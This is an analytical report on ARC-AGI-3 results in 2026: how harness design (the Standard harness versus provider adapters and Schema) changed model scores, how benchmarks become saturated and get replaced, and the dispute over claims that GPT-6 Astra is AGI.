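| | Official harness, July 2026 | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Dropped after every action | Kept, then summarised |
| Visible replies | Kept until the record is too long | Kept, then summarised |
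| Oldest pictures and moves | Dropped | Summarised |

### The launch policy and the Duke test

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, ARC Prize's policy was to use no harness for official scores. In practice it used a minimal one, since some software has to connect a model to a game. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, although a provider could run its own tools out of sight. The prompt ended with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model could write notes for later turns.

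ARC Prize wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the people who wrote the software around it, called a harness. To show how much a harness can raise the score, it published one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves. Less obvious help, such as strategy hints or well-chosen tools, can also raise a score on these games without making the model better at anything else.

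*ARC-AGI-3* supports this policy with an experiment. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

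One of ARC Prize's two conclusions is that neither reading the grid nor replying in the required format held the model back, because it got a nearly perfect score on tr87 in that format. That seems right, at least for tr87.

The evidence is weaker for the other conclusion, that gains from an engineered harness don't carry over to unseen games. The game tr87 was not one of the three the researchers worked from, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and failed on another. Few human testers finished the game where it failed. Results from one model on two games show that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, but not how often it helps.

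ARC Prize still saw value in harness research. It set up a separate community leaderboard for self-reported results, and it expected the most general ideas to end up inside commercial models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a technique outside researchers applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### Whether the Standard harness is the March setup

By September 2026, ARC Prize was calling its minimal setup the Standard harness. The prompt had changed since March, but the principle was the same: every provider gets the same interface, and the model has no tools and must write information down to keep it.

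ARC Prize changed its prompt after noticing that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, did not write out their reasoning in their replies. They returned only an action, so they had no notes to use on later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread on X from 1 June, announced the new prompt, which tells models explicitly that context will carry forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that doing so would cost $40,000.

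Those six are presumably the four launch models plus GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The early GPT and Gemini models therefore took no notes and lost their private reasoning after every move. Without a retest, nobody can say how much this lowered their scores. The prompt changed between GPT-5.4's score of 0.20% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, came after the change, so its official 7.8% is a better starting point for measuring Astra's progress.

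### OpenAI's two settings

That 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI's researchers because Sol had completed much longer games, including Pokémon FireRed. They reviewed recordings of Sol's play and found that it spent a long time reasoning before each action and made little progress. They attributed much of this to the harness, and on 29 July they published a test of that explanation.

They rebuilt the harness on OpenAI's current programming interface and turned on compaction and a feature that retains the model's private reasoning from move to move. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use both features.

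On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says Sol needed fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI published only the combined result, so it is unknown how much each feature contributed.

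OpenAI also used the released human recordings to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the same scale. Sol scored about 10 points below that with the new settings and 35 points below it without them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. The two scores come from different harnesses and different games, since Sol played the public games and official scores like Opus 5's use the semi-private set. In the official harness, Sol had scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't establish which model was better.

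### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carried forward the notes that the model saved. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, the same two features that OpenAI had turned on for Sol. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

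| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline results, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap is between 36 and 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

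The differences within the adapter column are too small to interpret. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, and the 1.3-point gap between high and maximum effort equals about 70% of one game's score, so it is not evidence that Astra plays worse at higher effort.

If each run covered all 55 semi-private games, the best Standard result cost about $475 per game and the best adapter result about $342. Human testers received about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the two results cost roughly 37 and 27 times as much. The twelve runs together cost about $358,500 at list prices, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

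The adapter also saved time and tokens. Across the public and semi-private games, ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses. On these, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. With 80 games and six effort levels, up to 480 combinations were possible, so the comparison leaves out most of the games that Astra struggled with in the Standard harness.

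The comparison with people comes from the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures don't measure Astra's efficiency in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now describes a pattern closer to on-off for leading models, which usually need about as many actions as a person once they understand how a game works. Brute-force programs still need far more.

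### Why more effort cost less

With the adapter, the cost fell with each increase in reasoning effort, and with the Standard harness, the maximum setting was the cheapest of the six. On the grid puzzles, by contrast, more effort made a task more expensive. ARC Prize does not give a reason, but one possible explanation is the way companies charge for models.

The harness must resend the game record with every request. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's tokenizer turns the grids into about one token per character, so sending a full record of 175,000 characters costs up to $1.75. The same money buys 35,000 tokens of reasoning, so extra reasoning can pay for itself if it saves even one move late in a game.

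The real saving per move is probably smaller, because OpenAI charges a separate rate for input it has recently processed. The explanation also doesn't fit every row. In the Standard harness, low effort cost less than medium, perhaps because Astra got stuck early in more games and ARC Prize's limit on actions ended them.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking would move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. This is a guess, and one run per setting can't confirm it, but it is consistent with OpenAI's diagnosis of Sol.

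### Which figures changed after publication

Press reports of revised scores concern OpenAI's launch announcement, not ARC Prize's results. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared versions of the announcement and found that scores on several benchmarks had changed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live page gave 99.99%. OpenAI told her that such changes between a draft and the final version were normal.

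In ARC Prize's table, Astra's adapter score was 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI says in its announcement that it reports the best score at any effort level, so the draft probably used the maximum-effort run and the final version used the best run. Reporting the best of six runs slightly overstates a model's performance, though here even the lowest score was 96.7%.

ARC Prize's own numbers seem to have stayed the same since launch day, when Buntz (2026) reported the same scores and costs in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. TNW found a post in which Chollet gave the Standard score as 66%, but the published table lists 62.7%.

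A more misleading comparison appeared in OpenAI's table, which put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but OpenAI stated in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own. Many readers, including TNW's reporters at first, repeated the comparison without the footnote. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

That comparison is also evidence against TNW's headline, which credits the score to the harness and not the model. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points in the Standard harness, while changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's best score. Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, on the public games. The adapter was necessary for a score near 100%, but it would not have been enough for Sol.

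### Identical conditions or normal use

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the only setup that treats every provider alike. If each company brings its own way of managing memory, a higher score may come from better summaries rather than a better model. Outsiders can't easily check this, since even ARC Prize doesn't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes.

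OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use a model. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a conversation, and its products work that way, so a harness that deletes this reasoning is testing a setup that customers don't normally get. OpenAI gains from this argument, but the features are documented and any developer can use them.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI's position. ARC Prize says that its testers and the models had the same information and affordances, but the testers could remember their plans from one key press to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model's plan carries over to the next move only if the model writes it in a note. A good model could still win this way, but its score would depend partly on how well it wrote notes.

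ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and dense than those of other models. In the game s5i5, Astra invented a compact shorthand to record the lengths of coloured mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls and the order of its remaining moves. A model that can reread dozens of past pictures cell by cell also has an advantage over the human testers, who had no such memory.

Testing models with the same software can still put some at a disadvantage. The original prompt was the same for every model, but it favored models that reason in their replies over those that reason privately. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, the official harness was not fully neutral.

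In reply to OpenAI's July post, Chollet said he would bar software made for the benchmark, or with knowledge of its format, but allow general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, each with its own label.

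His rule is workable because it depends on what a feature was built for rather than how much it helps. It may become harder to apply if companies tune their general memory features on games like these. For now, the adapter result is the better evidence of what Astra can learn to do in a new game. The Standard result is the better basis for ranking models from different companies, although it also measures note-taking.

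### Systems that write a program of the game

Some harnesses give the model much more than memory. In Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, the model writes a program that imitates the game by predicting the next picture from the current picture and an action. The model plans its moves inside this program. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions, and the model revises the program to correct them.

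While carrying out a plan, Schema also checks the program's predictions. As long as they hold, the harness makes the moves without calling the model. On the third level of ls20, for example, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but an object the program doesn't yet account for turns it blue. The harness then stops at once, discards the rest of the plan and reports the mismatch to the model.

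The results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort show how much such software can add to a score. OpenAI published the first two scores below, and Zeng and colleagues published the other two.

| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex, which can run code and keep files | 62.3% |
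| Schema | 96.7% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained about as much from Schema. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 99.2% in Schema.

To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human action counts. The complete system scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%, and removing the check during play lowered it the most, to 52.4%. In one level of ls20, the model without this check assumed it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

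All these scores come from the public games. Schema does not replay human moves, but its designers could study the 25 games while they built it, and designers can unintentionally tailor a harness to games they know. The experiment with the Duke harness shows that a gain on one game can be a poor predictor of the gain on another. The public scores are good evidence that current models can learn these particular games efficiently with the right tools, but they don't show that Schema would reach 99% on games its designers had never seen.

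Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that the method is not specific to ARC. With GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Schema won all 21 public games of the text benchmark DiG-bench, while a basic harness won 19. At medium effort, Schema won 19 and the basic harness won 11. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 hidden gems, Schema collected 33 gems in 36 hours, while the median among the top 50 human players was 29. After 20,673 actions each, Schema had 30 gems and Astra in Codex had 23.

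Astra also writes programs of this kind without Schema. When ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute code, Astra built a small library for the maze game tu93, with separate programs for finding routes, fighting guards and predicting patrols. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. ARC Prize gave Astra no code tools in the 99.9% run, so on those games Astra needed its memory but not a separate program.

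## Why saturated benchmarks are replaced and what saturation shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 left almost no room for later models to improve. Developers took just over five years to get a system to about 85% on ARC-AGI-1, and eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. They took a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3, although only with software that carries over a model's private reasoning from one move to the next.

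### The record on each version

ARC Prize (2024) reports that the contest record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The figures for commercial models since June 2026 come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of its tests. Contest entries are tested on the private tasks and commercial models on the semi-private ones, so their scores are not strictly comparable.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Tasks |
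|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | First contest winner | 20% | Private |
| | Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | Private |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, high compute | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Semi-private |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | Semi-private |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | Semi-private |
| | November 2025 | NVARC | 24% | Private |
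| | Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 53% | Semi-private |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% | Semi-private |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | Semi-private |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private |
| | December 2026 | Fields Model | 91.25% | Private |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are in two columns because the harness affects them so much. All the scores come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize's list does not name the harness behind each score, but the autumn scores in the right-hand column presumably come from the Provider Adapter, because they are far above the same models' Standard scores. The Standard scores for October and November come from the news site Paktechstan's report on ARC Prize's year-end results.

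| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

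Scores rose suddenly. In May, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* explained why the leading models scored below 1%. In July, the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extended the trend line and guessed that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. With the adapter, that happened in September. Claude Opus 5's score may understate what models could do in July, because ARC Prize had time to test it on the games at only one effort setting (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

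ARC-AGI-3 isn't saturated with the Standard harness. The three autumn models score between 49.8% and 81.2%, a wide enough spread to tell them apart. With the adapter, the same three score within 2.5 points of each other, and a difference that small could come from one or two games.

A benchmark that the best models have saturated can still be informative about others. ARC Prize lists a small Nvidia model that scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026, seven years after the puzzles came out. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone choosing between small models could still learn from all three versions.

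### The 2026 contest

The ARC Prize results of 4 December extended the pattern to systems that run without a commercial model. According to Paktechstan, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which no contest entry had done before. Chollet and colleagues reported that the best entry in 2025 scored 24%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026 with 91.25%. A press release from her side, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same score and adds that the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

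There is less reason to suspect a leak here than with a commercial score on the semi-private set, because contest entries run offline on private tasks. The result could still reflect heavy practice on similar puzzles, which also helped the previous year's winners.

Another entry, a model with 76 million parameters that its developers trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The model is tiny by current standards and was not trained on general text. Its result suggests that a system can solve about a third of these puzzles by learning about grid puzzles and little else, though in May 2025 such a score would have looked like a breakthrough in general reasoning.

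Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Fields Model finished 1.4 points behind, and a team from Nvidia came third with about 59%. The winning score is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, but the two are only loosely comparable because the contest used different games. Contest teams could also design their software for this one benchmark, while the Standard harness gives a model no special help. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for the games.

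### The argument for replacing a solved test

ARC Prize describes the aim of its series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Its case for new versions follows from that aim in three steps:

1. The series should measure what people can still do more easily or efficiently than machines.
2. A test on which the best machines score near the maximum cannot measure this.
3. The series therefore needs a new test, built around something that people still do better.

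Whether to replace a saturated benchmark depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to track progress over decades would prefer one fixed test, because its scores stay comparable. Scores can't be compared directly across ARC versions. A score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 has almost nothing in common with 30% on ARC-AGI-1, since ARC-AGI-3 combines efficiency with completion in games and ARC-AGI-1 measures the share of puzzles solved.

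The evidence for the second step is strong. Ten models on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, including a fast, cheap Google model and OpenAI's most expensive one. In July, before the games in ARC-AGI-3 were also close to saturation, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had identical scores on ARC-AGI-1 and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Some of that difference came from the harness, which suited OpenAI's model badly, but the models' scores on the grid puzzles in the two earlier benchmarks had not indicated that either would struggle with games.

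Saturation limits what researchers can learn from the score, but they can still measure other things on the same tasks. For example, a system can reach the maximum score while still costing far more than a person.

The third step assumes that people still do something better than AI, and that designers can turn it into a set of short tasks with a fair scoring rule. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so low scores at the launch of a new version are partly a result of how the tasks were chosen. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% was good evidence that ARC Prize had found a real weakness, but it did not measure how far AI was from people in general.

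Selection of this kind also makes fast improvement more likely. Suppose that designers could build tests around a hundred abilities, and that models are weak at ten of them for deep reasons and at ten others because nobody has trained them on anything similar. A test built around one of those twenty has about an even chance of targeting a gap in training, which the next round of training may remove. ARC-AGI-3 lasted five months, and the scores don't show whether models acquired a general ability to learn by exploring or developers fixed a gap in training once they had a reason to notice it.

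### Are the goalposts moving?

An obvious objection to replacing saturated benchmarks is that ARC Prize can say "not yet AGI" whatever the evidence. When a model fails the test, ARC Prize concludes that it is not AGI. When a later model passes, ARC Prize announces a harder test that the model fails. If this can go on forever, no result could show that a system is AGI.

The dates are evidence against the charge that ARC Prize changes its criteria after a model beats its benchmark. It showed the first ARC-AGI-3 games in the summer of 2025, soon after o3 had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so it was not responding to a model that had just beaten the earlier benchmark. ARC Prize also says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not prove AGI.

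Its public statements at the time were more ambitious. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as a way to detect AGI, and quoted Chollet as saying that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize kept to similar wording in September, when it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. Progress towards AGI is different from its arrival, however, and a reader of the April coverage could reasonably have expected the benchmark to signal that AGI had arrived.

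In December 2024, Chollet wrote about the o3 preview that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, each benchmark is an attempt to find such tasks. An AI system passing one benchmark proves little, but if researchers repeatedly failed to build the next one, that would be evidence that the gap between ordinary people and AI had closed.

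This does make the claim refutable in principle. In practice it has two weaknesses.

Failure to find a task that people can do and models cannot depends partly on how hard people look. A studio with six months and a large budget may find one that a studio with six weeks would miss. ARC Prize could make the criterion firmer by announcing the terms of the search beforehand. For example, it could give a studio one year, require that at least half of a random sample of adults succeed at each task, and agree to accept that the criterion is met if the best model matches those adults on every task the studio produces.

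The standard may also be too strict. Many people fail at something that most adults find easy, such as recognising faces or telling left from right, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A machine that did everything else as well as people could still fail Chollet's criterion because of one such weakness. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is equally strict.

The plans for the next version also give some reason to question his answer. Paktechstan reports that ARC Prize intends to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize said in September that the new version might cover open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

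Ordinary people do not find these things easy. Few of the testers in San Francisco could have improved an AI system in 90 minutes. If ARC-AGI-4 asks for inventions that only rare experts produce, then the tasks a machine fails will not be ones that people find easy, and it will be much harder to answer the charge that the designers are moving the goalposts. The designers could avoid this by asking for small inventions. A child who uses a spoon and a piece of string to reach a toy has had a new idea, and most adults could do something similar.

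### Other ways to deal with a full score

The simplest alternative to replacing a saturated test is to keep its tasks and score something else. Once several systems get nearly everything right, researchers can rank them by cost without the usual difficulty of comparing a cheap, weak system with an expensive, strong one.

The ARC puzzles still leave a lot of room for improvement on this measure. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest set of rules consistent with a puzzle's demonstrations. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks on an ordinary processor, taking about 30 seconds and costing $0.000035 per task. NVARC scored 24% in the 2025 contest at more than 5,000 times the cost per task, though it was tested on the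 private set. When Case and Danger combined the two programs, they scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that NVARC does not.

On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best adapter run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses on one game would cost 0.067 cents if bought as electricity, about half a million times less. The comparison overstates the gap, because OpenAI's price also covers chips, staff and profit, but it still shows that a system can get a perfect score on actions while the benchmark is far from saturated on computation. Prices keep changing, so cost rankings are mainly useful for comparing systems tested at about the same time.

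Another response is to put many tests on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. The usual method gives every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D, and assumes that the expected score depends on the difference between them. In its simplest form:

```
expected score  =  1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))
```

Software then finds the values of C and D that best fit all the known scores. In an invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a new one has a difficulty of 4.

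| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Y | 5 | 99% | 73% |

The two models differ by only 11 points on the old test but by 61 on the new one. Because both models took both tests, the method can place the tests on the same scale, and a saturated test does no harm as long as researchers add harder ones. They can then follow progress over many years without depending on any single benchmark.

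A composite reduces results on many tasks to one number, which can hide large differences between models. OpenAI lists Astra's score on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, as 61.2, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.1 for Claude Opus 5. Yet on ARC-AGI-3, in the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol and about twice as much as Opus 5. Either the ARC-AGI-3 games reveal a change that the composite averages away, or they exaggerate a narrow one. A composite score also has no built-in human baseline, so it cannot measure the gap between AI and humans that ARC Prize cares about.

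Some benchmarks are revised or dropped because the test itself is faulty. Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and in June 2026 it issued a second version that corrected errors in 42% of them. The corrections made the scores more trustworthy, but by September OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of the new version and called that tier saturated. OpenAI abandoned another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, after an audit found that some of its checks rejected correct repairs.

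Errors like these can hide saturation, because a model that gets every sound question right will still score below 100%. The ten scores of exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 may be an example. If the models had made independent mistakes, their scores would have varied. More likely, all ten fail the same one or two tasks, either because those tasks are exceptionally hard or because their official answers are wrong or ambiguous. ARC Prize could find out which by publishing the tasks, but that would make them useless for later tests.

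### Claims that Astra is AGI

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that when people look back in a few years and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him alongside critics of the scores. In its written announcement, OpenAI says only that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3.

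In a statement for OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" and as a meaningful step change. In its own post on the same results, ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. These statements are consistent because a system can match people on 55 small games and still fail to match them elsewhere.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also disputed the AGI claim within days. Live Science reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, the adapter changed what the model could remember, not its instructions, so the warnings don't describe those runs well. OpenAI also says the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. Rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, as the article notes, but by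 November models from Google and Anthropic had reached similar scores, apparently with adapters of their own.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. OpenAI has long defined it as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that the game scores don't show whether Astra can do this, and that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

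OpenAI also published results on practical work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, and 40.9% on a set of internal data science tasks. The tables include no human scores, so these results don't show how Astra compares with employees. Still, they make a perfect game score less convincing as evidence that OpenAI's economic definition has been met.

"Human parity" is also easy to misread, because the human baseline excludes the many testers who did not finish. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If that is roughly right for the semi-private games too, Astra's 62.7% in the Standard harness was already better than a typical tester's score. The case for human-level play on this kind of game is therefore stronger than the Standard score suggests, but these results don't establish general intelligence.

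The same argument resumed in milder words when later models came out. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies how people use AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" here means better than people at many things and oddly poor at others. Such a system isn't AGI under ARC Prize's definition, however well it does at its best tasks, but it would be under OpenAI's if its weaknesses didn't matter much for paid work.

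### From small games to open-ended work

ARC Prize lists the main limits of ARC-AGI-3. The games have a narrow scope and format, their mechanics are deterministic, and their goals are closed-ended. Each of these makes learning easier than it is in most real work.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If a player pushes a block and it doesn't move, one try is enough to conclude that the block can't move from there. If pushing a movable block works only 80% of the time, a careful player has to try several times before concluding that. A movable block would fail to move three times in a row less than 1% of the time, so after three failures the player can be fairly confident that the block can't move. Learning about customers, patients or markets is more like the second case, and usually far noisier.

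A closed-ended goal is one that the game can check. The player may have to guess what winning means, but the software reports a win, so a wrong guess soon becomes obvious. Someone asked to improve a school or write a good history of a war gets no such signal. They must decide what would count as success, and other people may disagree with them for years.

The games also take people only minutes, and a player who loses a life only has to use more actions. A model that learns perfectly from 50 moves may still lose track of a three-month project or delete something it cannot restore.

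The games are still relevant because open-ended work also involves exploring, forming a theory and revising it. According to Paktechstan, ARC Prize argued in its year-end post that recently reported mathematical proofs, one from OpenAI and another from a mathematician working with Claude, draw on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. If so, the benchmark detected abilities that matter well beyond games.

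But mathematics shares the features that make the games easy to learn from. A rule of logic works every time, and a proof is either valid or not. Success in mathematics is evidence that progress on games can extend to other formal problems, which is a large step, but not that it can extend to work where nobody can check the answer. ARC Prize seems to agree, since it describes the year's progress as the ability to work through open problems once people have formalised them.

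### Do the scores predict anything else?

A useful test of reasoning should help predict how a model will do on other tasks. ARC Prize has not published a study of this, but existing tables allow some rough checks.

Skill at the puzzles in the first two versions of ARC-AGI seems nearly necessary for doing well at the games in the third, but it is not enough. ARC Prize lists six models that scored below 70% on ARC-AGI-2 and also played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and none scored above about 10% on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Different harnesses may explain part of that contrast.

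The July models are better than the autumn ones for comparing other abilities, because the July models had not yet reached the ceiling. Claude Opus 5 scored about four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's launch tables give both models' scores on 18 other tests and indices of capability, and Opus 5 was ahead on 11 of them, compared with the nine expected by chance.

The split by type of work is more interesting. The table shows some of the tests, with Astra added.

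| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
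| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| ExploitBench (cyberattacks) | 78.5% | 70% | 100% |

Opus 5 did better than Sol on office work, computer use and programming, and worse on mathematics, science questions, health and cybersecurity. This split is weak evidence of what ARC-AGI-3 predicts, because with only two models it is easy to find a pattern after looking at the results. It could mean that ARC-AGI-3 predicts performance on tasks with many steps rather than knowledge, which would fit the benchmark's design, but Sol was better at cyberattacks, which also take many steps. Sol's low ARC-AGI-3 score also depended on the harness, so the order of the two models on that benchmark is uncertain.

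The size of a gain on the games is a poor predictor of gains elsewhere. The Standard score rose eightfold from Sol to Astra. AutomationBench scores more than doubled, but scores on DeepSWE, which tests programming, rose by only 1.4 points.

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores no longer predict which will do better on other tasks. The best ARC-AGI-3 scores of Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are all between 97.7% and 99.95%, with Astra's the highest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, while Astra scored 29.8%, so anyone who used ARC-AGI-3 scores to choose a model for a robot would have chosen the wrong one. On AutomationBench, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%, both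 about ten points or more above Astra.

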